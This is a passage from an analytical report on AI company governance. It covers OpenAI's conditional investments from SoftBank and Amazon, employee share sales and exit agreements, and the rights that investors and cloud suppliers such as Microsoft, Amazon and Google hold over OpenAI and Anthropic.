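| It does not, and co-investors add nothing | $10bn | $10bn | $20bn |

### What a refusal would have cost

If the nonprofit's board had refused the restructuring, OpenAI would have lost between $10 billion and $20 billion of the SoftBank round. If the 2024 investors had also demanded their money back, the total loss would have been between $16.6 billion and $26.6 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*.

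But OpenAI's loss would have been smaller than that amount, because it would also have sold less of itself. If we treat SoftBank's interests as ordinary shares, $40 billion bought 40 ÷ 300, or 13.3% of the company, whereas $20 billion would have bought 20 ÷ 280, or 7.1%. The cost of refusing depended on the terms on which OpenAI could replace the missing $20 billion. If other investors had been willing to provide it at the same valuation, OpenAI would have lost little except time. If they had insisted on half the valuation, OpenAI would have had to sell them 12.5% of the company instead of 6.7%.

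Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported that SoftBank would have the option to cut its contribution and that OpenAI could look for other investors to make up the difference. Finding them would have been hard because the payment and the deadline both fell in December. Any new investor would also have known that SoftBank had just reduced its commitment and that the limit on returns was staying.

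SoftBank had reasons not to press OpenAI too hard. By December it would already have had several billion dollars in the company, and leaving OpenAI short of cash would have hurt that investment. SoftBank was also allowed, but not required, to pay less, so it could have paid in full or extended the deadline. The directors could reasonably have treated a $20 billion loss as the worst case and expected to lose less.

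Agreeing was expensive too, though the nonprofit rather than the company would bear that cost. Take a fund that invests $1 billion with a limit of ten times its money. It sees a one in ten chance that its stake will grow to $30 billion, and otherwise expects the stake to be worth $500 million. Its average outcome, in billions of dollars, is

*with the limit: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45*

*without the limit: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.45*

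Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit could expect to receive the $2 billion difference from this one investment. Removing the limit gives that expected amount to the fund. OpenAI therefore had to compensate the nonprofit, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cited reports of a plan to give it a stake worth about $37.5 billion. Whether that was a fair price depended mostly on how likely one thought enormous returns were. The directors had to judge this as a deadline for a much more tangible sum approached.

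### The change of plan in May 2025

Ghaffary's source said that when OpenAI signed with SoftBank, it still intended to make its for-profit arm independent of the nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) reports that Musk sued to stop the plan and made an unsuccessful bid for the nonprofit, while former employees and nonprofit leaders appealed to regulators.

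In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the for-profit company. The nonprofit would continue to appoint the company's directors, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware wanted. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, which would turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and remove the limit on returns.

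Keeping the nonprofit board in control appeared to be a defeat for the investors. The 2024 round had reportedly depended on ending that control, so the investors, who had put in $6.6 billion, now had grounds to demand a refund or a lower valuation. If investors could decide such questions through their funding, the board would probably have gone ahead with the change, or the investors would have withdrawn.

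Co-investors in SoftBank's OpenAI round eventually put in $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned, even though they knew by then that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Either the nonprofit's control had never mattered much to them, or it mattered less than owning part of the company.

SoftBank's published condition supports the same conclusion, since it covered only the division of profits, not who appoints the board. OpenAI could therefore keep the nonprofit in control and still qualify for the full $40 billion. The notice only summarizes the deal for SoftBank's shareholders, so the parties may have agreed on more, but SoftBank later paid in full.

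The episode is evidence that a board can drop something its investors reportedly asked for and still get their money. But the board never refused to remove the limit on returns, which was what investors wanted most, so the episode is only weak evidence that it could have. The push for nonprofit control also came largely from two public officials whose consent the company needed. The directors might have made the same choice without them, but we can't tell from the events of May 2025.

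The deadline may even have strengthened the attorneys general. OpenAI stood to lose billions if it was still arguing with them at the end of the year, so it had a reason to concede the point on control quickly. It also needed Microsoft's consent, which gave it the same reason to settle Microsoft's demands. A deadline meant to hurry one party tends to strengthen the other parties to the negotiation if they can wait.

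### The payment of December 2025

The Information reported that SoftBank's board had approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025, and SoftBank paid on 26 December.

According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), this payment and the $7.5 billion it paid in April fulfilled its share of the agreement. Co-investors contributed another $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion. SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI.

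### The 2026 round

Two months later SoftBank promised another $30 billion, this time without asking for a change in structure. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists three instalments of $10 billion, due on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, subject only to "customary closing conditions". These usually require that the company's statements in the contract are still true and that no court or regulator has blocked the deal. A stock market listing could bring the later payments forward, but SoftBank owed them whether or not OpenAI listed, and it made all three payments on time.

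The terms of 2026 may have been milder because OpenAI had become harder to bargain with. Its valuation before the new money was $730 billion, 2.8 times the figure a year earlier, and other investors were eager to take part. SoftBank also had no further structural changes to ask for, since the recapitalisation had already given it ordinary preferred shares with no limit on returns. The milder terms therefore don't show that investors had stopped caring about structure.

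Amazon promised $50 billion in the same round but paid only $15 billion at first. It announced that the other $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". Two days before the deal, while the two companies were still negotiating, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that these conditions were a stock market listing or an "AGI milestone". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across a wide range of tasks.

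GeekWire then went through the filings that Amazon made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, and two events could oblige it to:

- A "Mandatory Funding Event" required it to buy all of them within five business days. Amazon blacked out the definition of this event.
- If OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing and notified Amazon, Amazon had to buy all of them within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever came later.

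The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate collaboration agreement between the two companies terminated. They have not published that agreement, so outsiders do not know what could end it. Amazon's terms are not unique, since Anthropic's suppliers have also bought its stock under terms tied to milestones.

Nobody has confirmed that the blacked-out event was AGI. Altman's statement that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached" does not rule this out, although GeekWire read it that way, because a deal that stops at AGI is the opposite of one that pays out at AGI. An AGI milestone would matter for governance because $35 billion would depend on a judgment about OpenAI's own technology, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to judge that it had succeeded.

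Unlike SoftBank's 2025 clause, the listing condition let OpenAI trigger the investment. If the board needed cash, it could get up to $35 billion from Amazon by taking the company public, on top of whatever it raised from new shareholders. This made listing more attractive, but staying private carried no immediate penalty, and the offer stood for almost three years.

Amazon paid early. OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026), but it did not go public that summer. Amazon had paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion by early August, according to a short item in an e-commerce newsletter (Drecksler, *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, 2026). Amazon did not explain in its filing what had released the money. The mandatory event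 called for the whole sum within five business days, so payment in two parts looks more like a voluntary purchase, although two payments a few days apart on either side of 30 June would also have met that deadline.

### Why SoftBank would gain from an early listing

SoftBank sold other assets and borrowed to fund its investments in OpenAI, which came to $64.6 billion by October 2026. In the last three months of 2025 alone, it and its subsidiaries took on another $27 billion of debt, according to Narioka and Brown in *SoftBank Loads Up On Debt to Pay for OpenAI Bet*, and it sold more than $9 billion of shares in Nvidia and T-Mobile.

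SoftBank arranged a bridge loan, which is short-term credit used until longer-term money arrives, for the 2026 instalments of its investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the size as $40 billion and the final repayment date as 25 March 2027. SoftBank had to repay the banks within a year, but it had put the money into shares it could not sell on any exchange.

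A listing would have made it much easier for investors to sell their shares or borrow against them. Once a company's shares trade publicly, an investor can sell some of them, usually after a waiting period, and banks can see what the rest are worth. The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026) reports that SoftBank's talks about a loan against its OpenAI stake had stalled because a private company is difficult to value.

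SoftBank obtained a $10 billion loan in August 2026. The borrower formally pledged only a cash account, as Singh (2026) explains in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, although press reports generally described SoftBank's OpenAI shares as the collateral. A large fall in the value of those shares can still force the borrower to add cash or repay the loan. The loan runs for two years and SoftBank guarantees it, according to 金融界's *软银(SFTBY.US)AI豪赌再加码！抵押OpenAI股份获百亿美元贷款* (2026). The same article quotes an analyst at the credit rating agency S&P who considered OpenAI a very fragile asset because of intense competition and the risk that new AI technology would overtake it.

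Borrowing to invest gives SoftBank a stronger interest in OpenAI's valuation than an investor who paid with its own cash would have. Suppose OpenAI's board held back a major model for six months and the valuation fell by a third. Any shareholder would lose on paper, but SoftBank might also have to find cash for its lenders just when its largest holding had become harder to borrow against.

SoftBank's ratio of debt to the value of its investments, which its creditors watch, would also rise. SoftBank put this ratio at 17% in March 2026 and has promised to keep it below 25% in normal times. S&P, which counts some loans that SoftBank leaves out, put it at 33%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*.

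A listing would not remove these risks, and it could make some of them materialize sooner. A private company's valuation changes only when someone invests or appraises it, whereas a public share price can drop by a third in a week. SoftBank could sell its shares more easily, but its lenders would see every fall in their price.

The most pressing deadline disappeared in September 2026. SoftBank announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the outstanding $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early. It paid its last instalment to OpenAI out of $11.1 billion that it raised that month by selling high-yield corporate bonds, which pay more because investors see a higher risk of default. The sale set a world record for such bonds, according to Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026).

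李's *OpenAI IPO年内无望，软银变现窗口或再延后，五年期CDS飙至三年新高* reported in mid-September that Altman had said OpenAI would not list in 2026. The price of insuring SoftBank's debt against default had risen to its highest since 2023, at about $385,000 a year for every $10 million. SoftBank therefore had an interest in an early listing, but OpenAI, its largest investment, postponed it. OpenAI was discussing a new private round at a valuation of more than $1.2 trillion, and with that option it did not need to list on one shareholder's timetable.

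### Fair terms or a price on the board's vote?

Critics object that conditional investments put a price on the board's decision before the board has made it. CNBC took this view of SoftBank's 2025 clause, writing that it "ramps up the pressure" on OpenAI to convert. A charity's directors are supposed to consider whether a restructuring serves the charity's purpose, and OpenAI's directors had to do so knowing that rejecting or delaying the conversion would cost the company at least $10 billion.

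The pressure affected negotiations over the details as well as the final vote. A board that wanted a larger stake for the nonprofit, or stronger powers over safety, could get them only by delaying agreement, which left less time before the deadline. Even a director who favoured the restructuring therefore had less room to bargain over its terms.

Defenders reply that a share of unlimited profits is worth more than a share of limited ones, so investors had no obligation to pay the same price for both. They can add that the directors at least knew from the contract what they stood to lose, while in November 2023 the board had to guess.

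Removing the limit on returns required the approval of the nonprofit's board, which consisted of Altman, Taylor and seven others, according to National Technology News. OpenAI was already discussing a new structure with lawyers before the 2024 round closed, and in December 2024, three months before SoftBank's agreement, its board announced a plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. This timing makes it hard to argue that SoftBank forced the idea on a reluctant board, although the investors of October 2024 may have helped to shape the plan.

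Consent to an investor's condition counts for less if the person giving it needs the money or stands to gain. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, and ThePrint reported that the restructuring under discussion would give Altman equity, which he did not then have. The other directors could outvote him, but he negotiated with the investors as chief executive and may have had a personal stake in the condition they set.

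The defence is strong for a lower valuation, which only adjusts the price to what the investor will own. It is weaker for SoftBank's clause, under which OpenAI would have lost funding even if it had been willing to sell the limited claims at a lower price. It is weakest for the refund reported in the 2024 round. OpenAI would already have spent that $6.6 billion on chips and salaries by October 2026, so the board would have had to raise the same sum again to keep the old structure.

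## Employee share sales and the independence of staff

SoftBank and Thrive bought some of their OpenAI shares from the company's employees. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of stock by June 2026.

A board that wants to hold back a product needs employees who will warn it about problems and who will keep working after an unpopular decision. Shares that an employee can't yet sell give her a reason to protect the valuation and to side with whoever seems to be protecting it. Cash from selling shares makes it easier for her to object or resign, so whoever controls the sales can affect how independent employees are.

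### How a tender offer works

The company decides whether to hold a tender offer and negotiates a price with the buyers, who are often existing investors. The price is usually close to that of the last funding round, as Smalera (2026) explains in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. But OpenAI's staff sold at a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, six months after SoftBank agreed to invest at $300 billion.

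The company also decides who may sell. The shares must have vested, and OpenAI adds a two-year rule, though reports differ on what that rule requires. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) says sellers in the 2025 offer needed at least two years at the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, says they had to have held the shares for two years.

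A cap then limits how much each person can sell. If people still want to sell more than the buyers will take, the company chooses whose orders to cut.

Suppose an engineer who joined OpenAI three years ago has $12 million in vested shares, $9 million of it from grants more than two years old. Under the $10 million cap, she can sell $10 million if the two-year rule concerns her years of service, or $9 million if it concerns how long she has held the shares. Either way, she keeps at least $2 million in vested shares, plus any unvested shares, and must wait for the next sale to sell more. A colleague who joined last year cannot sell any shares.

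Outside buyers can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price. The company decides almost everything else, including whether investors may sell alongside staff. Clark reported that OpenAI kept its investors out of the 2025 sale, so employees did not have to compete with them for buyers.

### OpenAI's sales from 2024 to 2026

Altman's dismissal had put the tender offer in doubt, but it closed in early 2024 at the original $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Later sales were much larger.

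| Date | Buyer | Valuation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $157bn | up to $1.6bn |
| Mid-2025 | SoftBank | $300bn | $1bn |
| October 2025 | Thrive, SoftBank and others | $500bn | $6.6bn |
| August 2026 | OpenAI itself, reportedly | $852bn | about $7bn |

In the first of these, SoftBank offered $210 a unit. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that roughly 400 current and former employees were eligible and had until Christmas Eve to decide. If all had taken part and SoftBank had bought the full amount, they would have received an average of $4 million each. OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees by then, so at least four in five could not sell.

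More than 600 people sold shares in October 2025 for a total of $6.6 billion, an average of slightly less than $11 million each. This is over eight times the average that staff could have expected from the 2023 offer if everyone had sold.

About 75 people, an eighth of the sellers, sold the maximum of $30 million each. Together they received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the money, while the other 525 or so sellers averaged $8.3 million. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had tripled the cap from $10 million at investors' request.

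Reporting from the time supports a valuation of $500 billion for this sale. Clark reported that price in August, while the parties were still talking, and Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, gave the same figure when the deal closed, citing a person familiar with it. Some accounts give a lower valuation. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's report seven months after the sale, puts it at around $400 billion.

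OpenAI had allowed its staff to sell more than $10 billion in that sale, so they kept at least a third of what they could have sold. Ghaffary's source thought this might show confidence in the company. OpenAI's next funding round valued it at $730 billion before the new money. Ignoring any other shares issued in between, $1 million of unsold shares would have grown to about $1.46 million within five months.

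### When the company is the buyer

In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, with no outside investors taking part. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* attributes this to a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) adds that the company had been preparing the sale since closing its $122 billion funding round in March.

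Having the company buy employees' shares with its own cash removes a source of pressure that the directors faced in 2023, when Thrive could withhold the money. The company can promise that a sale will go ahead whoever is chief executive, and a board in a dispute with management could make that promise itself.

The promise would be expensive to keep. The company would be spending cash it needs for chips and salaries, which investors would eventually have to replace. If the dispute caused the valuation to fall, paying the old price would also overpay the sellers at the expense of everyone who kept their shares, including the OpenAI Foundation. And in ordinary times executives organise the sale, so staff are more likely to associate the money with them than with the directors.

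Employees' need to sell their shares puts pressure on the company. According to 金融界, Javier Avalos, chief executive of the private-market data firm Caplight, said that OpenAI's employees had held fully vested stock for some time and that a company at this stage is under pressure to let them sell. The article also says that holding shares in a company that stays private can cause tax and cash-flow problems for staff. A stock market listing would solve those problems, so employees, like SoftBank, have a reason to want one early.

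### Anthropic's staff held on

Anthropic held its second tender offer in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company planned to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, the same valuation it was discussing with investors for a new funding round. Investors were reportedly ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, but employees offered to sell less.

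The usual explanation is that employees who kept their shares expected a better price after the company's stock market listing. Smalera (2026) reported that within a month of the sale Anthropic had received offers to invest at a valuation of $800 billion, and that its implied value on Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, had passed $1 trillion. By that measure, the shares employees kept were worth almost three times as much on paper as at the time of the sale.

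Only a small fraction of a private company's shares are traded on such a marketplace, and Smalera works for Augment, a firm whose affiliate brokers private shares. The $800 billion offers are a better guide to the share price, and they still imply one more than twice what the staff had turned down.

Anthropic employees had a chance to sell their shares and mostly chose not to. An employee who needs money for a house or a divorce will sell at whatever price she can get, so the unsold stock suggests that few employees felt financially trapped. But those who kept their shares also had more to lose if the next few months went badly. Anything that delayed the listing, such as a public dispute over safety, would have cost them money.

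### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI had much stronger ways to influence people who left. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement restricting what they could say. According to a passage of the article quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all of their vested equity.

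Vested shares are pay for work already done, so this was a threat to take back past wages. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called it "egregious and unusual". Most employees had accepted the arrangement without noticing it, in joining paperwork that required them to sign a general release within sixty days of leaving or lose their units. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

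Altman responded that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and said he had not known about the practice. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023 for the holding company that managed staff equity. Altman had signed them, and they gave the company wide discretion over former employees' holdings. He may not have read every clause, but his signature makes it harder to excuse his not knowing.

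OpenAI could also hurt former employees financially without cancelling their units. Staff who did not sign the release would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", according to an exit agreement quoted in CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). With no stock market listing expected, they might have had nobody to sell their units to for years.

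Another clause let the company buy out a former employee at "Fair Market Value" at any time. This alarmed staff because they had told the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when granted. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced anyone to sell for nothing. It also said it had offered all eligible former employees the same price, whatever they had signed.

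If that is true, OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the threat could still deter people from talking to journalists, because they had to go by what the contract allowed. One former employee wrote to the company in May 2024 to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell, and when he and others could "feel safe from retaliation". CNBC reported in June that he had not received an answer.

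### Unequal access to sales

Even people who signed had worse terms after leaving. In at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million, while former employees could sell only $2 million, usually months later. OpenAI aimed to hold about one sale a year, so a former researcher with $10 million in vested units would need about five years to sell them all, whereas a current one could do so in a single sale.

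Former employees who had joined competitors could sell only through private transactions with OpenAI or with investors it had approved. OpenAI said the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer the same information, which in the past had included details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. This is a good reason to keep a competitor's staff out of the main offer, but it does not explain why someone who had left to teach or retire should have a limit one-fifth as high as a current employee's.

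Larry Albukerk, whose firm EB Exchange helps technology workers sell private shares, told CNBC that companies have a lot of freedom in how they run these sales if the contract allows it. He still thought OpenAI was making a mistake, because current employees can see how it treats former employees and will eventually become former employees themselves.

### What OpenAI changed in 2024

OpenAI retreated within weeks of Piper's article. In May 2024 it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. In June it changed the rules for share sales as well. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that:

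- current and former employees would have the same sales limit
- people who worked for competitors could join the official tender offers
- OpenAI would no longer enforce any clause that forced people to sell at fair market value

OpenAI kept one preference for current staff. If people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy, it would cut former employees' orders first. That December, eligible holders had stock worth about $2 billion, and SoftBank was offering to buy $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell, OpenAI would have cut the full $400 million difference from former employees' orders, although Goldman reported that the company guaranteed each of them at least $2 million.

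The same sale showed how far the policy on competitors had shifted. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to qualify to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

Employees who wanted to donate their shares had to wait longer. OpenAI had sometimes let current staff donate equity to charity, with tax benefits, but former employees could be left out, and the 2024 changes did not address this. In *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*, Field describes years of frustration before the company agreed to let both groups donate.

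The reforms removed the explicit penalty for speaking out but left OpenAI in control of the timing and size of share sales. The company had told staff that even the annual schedule depended on how it and the market were doing. It can no longer easily single out one critic, but it can still postpone a sale for everyone, and staff may blame whoever caused the delay.

### How unsold shares discourage dissent

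Suppose an employee owns $5 million in shares and is thinking of going public with a safety problem. If the news lowers the company's valuation by 10%, she loses $500,000, and a thousand colleagues with the same holdings lose $500 million between them. Even if she is willing to accept her own loss, she may hesitate to impose losses on her colleagues.

The best direct evidence that OpenAI's staff felt this kind of pressure comes from people it released from their agreements. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023, wrote in 2024 that he had signed the non-disparagement agreement only to avoid losing his vested equity. Nobody can say how many others did the same, because the agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Hilton's case concerns the threat of forfeiture, which OpenAI has since dropped, so it is weaker evidence about employees who merely hope that the share price will rise.

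Research on ordinary companies comes closer to the situation of staff at AI developers. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, studied companies that had misstated their accounts. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting than in the surrounding years, and more than comparable companies did. The misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

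The pattern fits the idea that managers use equity to buy employees' silence, or at least that equity has this effect, but does not prove it. A company with an inflated share price may grant options simply because they are a cheap way to pay people.

Exposing accounting fraud almost always lowers the share price, because the price was based on false numbers. But a warning that an AI model could help someone make a weapon might leave the price unchanged if investors expect the harm to fall on other people. An employee who holds shares would then have less to lose by speaking up, but she would also have no financial reason to want the problem fixed.

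Employee owners sometimes speak up more than other workers. *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* (Freeman, Kruse and Blasi, 2010) surveyed staff at companies with employee ownership or profit sharing, and found that those with a larger stake were more likely to act when a colleague was shirking. Financial self-interest would lead us to expect this, since shirking costs the other owners money. By the same logic, share ownership should make staff more willing to report a bug that could embarrass the company, but less willing to question a profitable launch.

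### What money in the bank changes

Whistleblowers often lose their jobs. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. An employee with several million dollars in cash can cope with these consequences much more easily than one with a mortgage and company equity they can't sell.

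Some former employees spoke out without that financial security. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He told the New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed that spring, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign. After OpenAI changed its policy, Kokotajlo did not have to forfeit his units, but he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

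Their choices prove that equity does not silence everyone, but they are weak evidence about the typical employee, because someone willing to give up most of his savings on principle is unusual. Kokotajlo's refusal also helped expose the agreements, and the policy changes that followed reduced the financial risk to others of speaking out. Goldman (2025) reported that nine former OpenAI employees were among the more than 30 signatories of the April 2025 open letter against the company's restructuring. By then, signing no longer put their vested shares at risk.

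Selling some shares reduces an employee's fear of ruin more than it reduces the amount she has at stake. An employee with $200,000 in savings and $5 million in shares would lose 96% of her wealth if the company collapsed. A colleague who has already sold $11 million in shares and still holds $20 million would lose 65%. The colleague would still be rich, so she can afford to resign in protest. But she would lose four times as many dollars, and if she cares about what that money could do for her family or a charity, she has a stronger reason than the first employee to keep the valuation high.

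A tender offer barely reduces top executives' financial stake in their company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion. If he sold up to the $30 million cap, he would cash out about a thousandth of that.

The companies use share sales to persuade people to stay, and do not seem worried that the sales will encourage people to leave. Clark reported that several OpenAI employees had left for Meta in 2025, including a co-creator of ChatGPT, and described share sales as an important way for startups to keep talented staff. Smalera argues that regular tender offers have become a form of pay. In his view, the high cap in 2025 was meant for the few researchers who were getting the largest offers from competitors.

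If he is right, the prospect of another sale next year encourages employees to stay more than the money from the last one encourages them to leave. OpenAI and its investors would be unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a sale they expected to cause many employees to leave. But the sales may still make the employees who stay more independent. One with $11 million may well stay for the next sale and argue more freely in meetings because she no longer needs the salary.

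OpenAI's two-year rule would allow a fairly good test of whether cash from share sales makes employees more independent. Employees hired a few months before the cutoff could sell, while otherwise similar people hired a few months after it could not. If cash has this effect, the first group should resign, complain and sign public letters more often. OpenAI has the records to make this comparison, but outsiders do not. Without it, there is better evidence that equity discourages dissent than that cash encourages it.

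Some staff have spoken out while holding large amounts of unsold stock. In late July 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly called on the United States to control the speed of AI development. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. But government rules that slowed every developer would hurt a company's position less than a delay it imposed on itself, so such an appeal costs shareholders less than a demand that the employees' own company stop.

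### After a stock market listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 weakens the company's control over when its employees can sell their shares. Once the shares are free for resale, staff can sell them through a broker on any trading day, without needing the company to find a buyer or approve them as sellers. A former employee who criticizes the company can therefore sell on the same terms as a loyal current employee.

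Employees may still have to wait to sell after their company lists, because companies usually impose a lock-up, a period in which existing holders cannot sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reports that Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual, while also letting some holders sell in the offering itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that an amended filing set out a series of later dates on which more restricted stock may become eligible for resale. Until those dates, employees can watch their share price every day but cannot sell, which may make them more nervous about bad news than they were when the company was private.

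Anthropic's employees also received Class E shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as having votes on certain limited matters and no economic value. Unlike their ordinary stock, these shares give employees nothing to gain from a sale.

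## Rights held by investors and computing suppliers

Unlike the employees' Class E shares, the stock held by Anthropic's two largest cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, has economic value but no vote on general matters. Zinner reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Their influence over the company comes from contracts and the computing power and money those contracts cover.

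### A director chosen by investors

Yasmin Razavi held the board seat that investors filled at Anthropic before its listing. She had one vote, like every other director, but earlier versions of the charter had given the investors' director more power. According to loops, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director, and a secret agreement listed those decisions.

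The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect a bare majority of the board. Under the earlier rule, that majority would have fallen just short of the threshold for the listed decisions, since three directors out of five make up 60% of a board and four out of seven make up 57%. If the investors' director objected, the Trust's directors would have needed one more vote to overrule her, so she had less than a full veto.

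By autumn 2026 little of this power remained in the charter. The directors could issue certain new shares, such as those for a new employee stock plan, without the approval of the investors' director, but this triggered protections against dilution for existing investors and made the issue more expensive. After the listing, investors lost their separate seat, and shareholders now elect three of the seven directors in a general vote.

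### Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI

A board observer may attend meetings but not vote. Microsoft heard of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI only at the last minute. It obtained an observer seat on OpenAI's board after his return in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. An observer would normally hear about a plan to dismiss the chief executive much earlier, although a board can usually ask observers to leave for sensitive discussions.

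Observers can also affect a meeting by speaking or just by being there. Directors may not want to discuss how to depend less on Microsoft while someone from Microsoft is in the room.

After Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, a spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular meetings for stakeholders, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

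Microsoft once had a closer connection to OpenAI's board through Reid Hoffman, who was a director of both companies for more than three years until he left OpenAI's board in March 2023. Unlike an observer, he had a vote. If he had still been on the board that November, the four directors who dismissed Altman would have faced three others instead of two, and they might have found it harder to keep their plan from Microsoft.

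### Consultation and consent

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents about their partnerships, and it received contracts that the public has not seen. Its staff published their findings a year later, based on what the companies had submitted by September 2024. The staff removed many names and details to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding describes.

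At least one of the three partnerships let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and one gave it input on a subject that the FTC staff redacted. The staff thought these rights might let a cloud company influence a developer. They added that the rights varied in how far the companies had exercised them and in how much they could affect the developer's daily operations.

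None of these rights lets a supplier block a decision, but advance notice gives it time to lobby directors or prepare a response, such as the job offers Microsoft had to put together over a weekend in 2023.

The cloud companies also learned a great deal about the developers' finances. One received weekly data on its partner's revenue, along with updates on customers. A part-time director may well see such figures less often. A supplier that knows more than the board could gain some of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority" over it.

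A consent right is stronger, because the holder can demand something in return for agreeing. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for its recapitalisation. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced its support for the OpenAI board's plan and a new agreement between the two companies. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and longer rights to OpenAI's technology. It also gave up some of its existing rights, so the agreement looks like a two-sided bargain.

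### What Microsoft may do with OpenAI's technology

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. The table compares the main terms, using the October announcement, the FTC report and the April announcement by Microsoft (2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and an API lets other companies' software use a model.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
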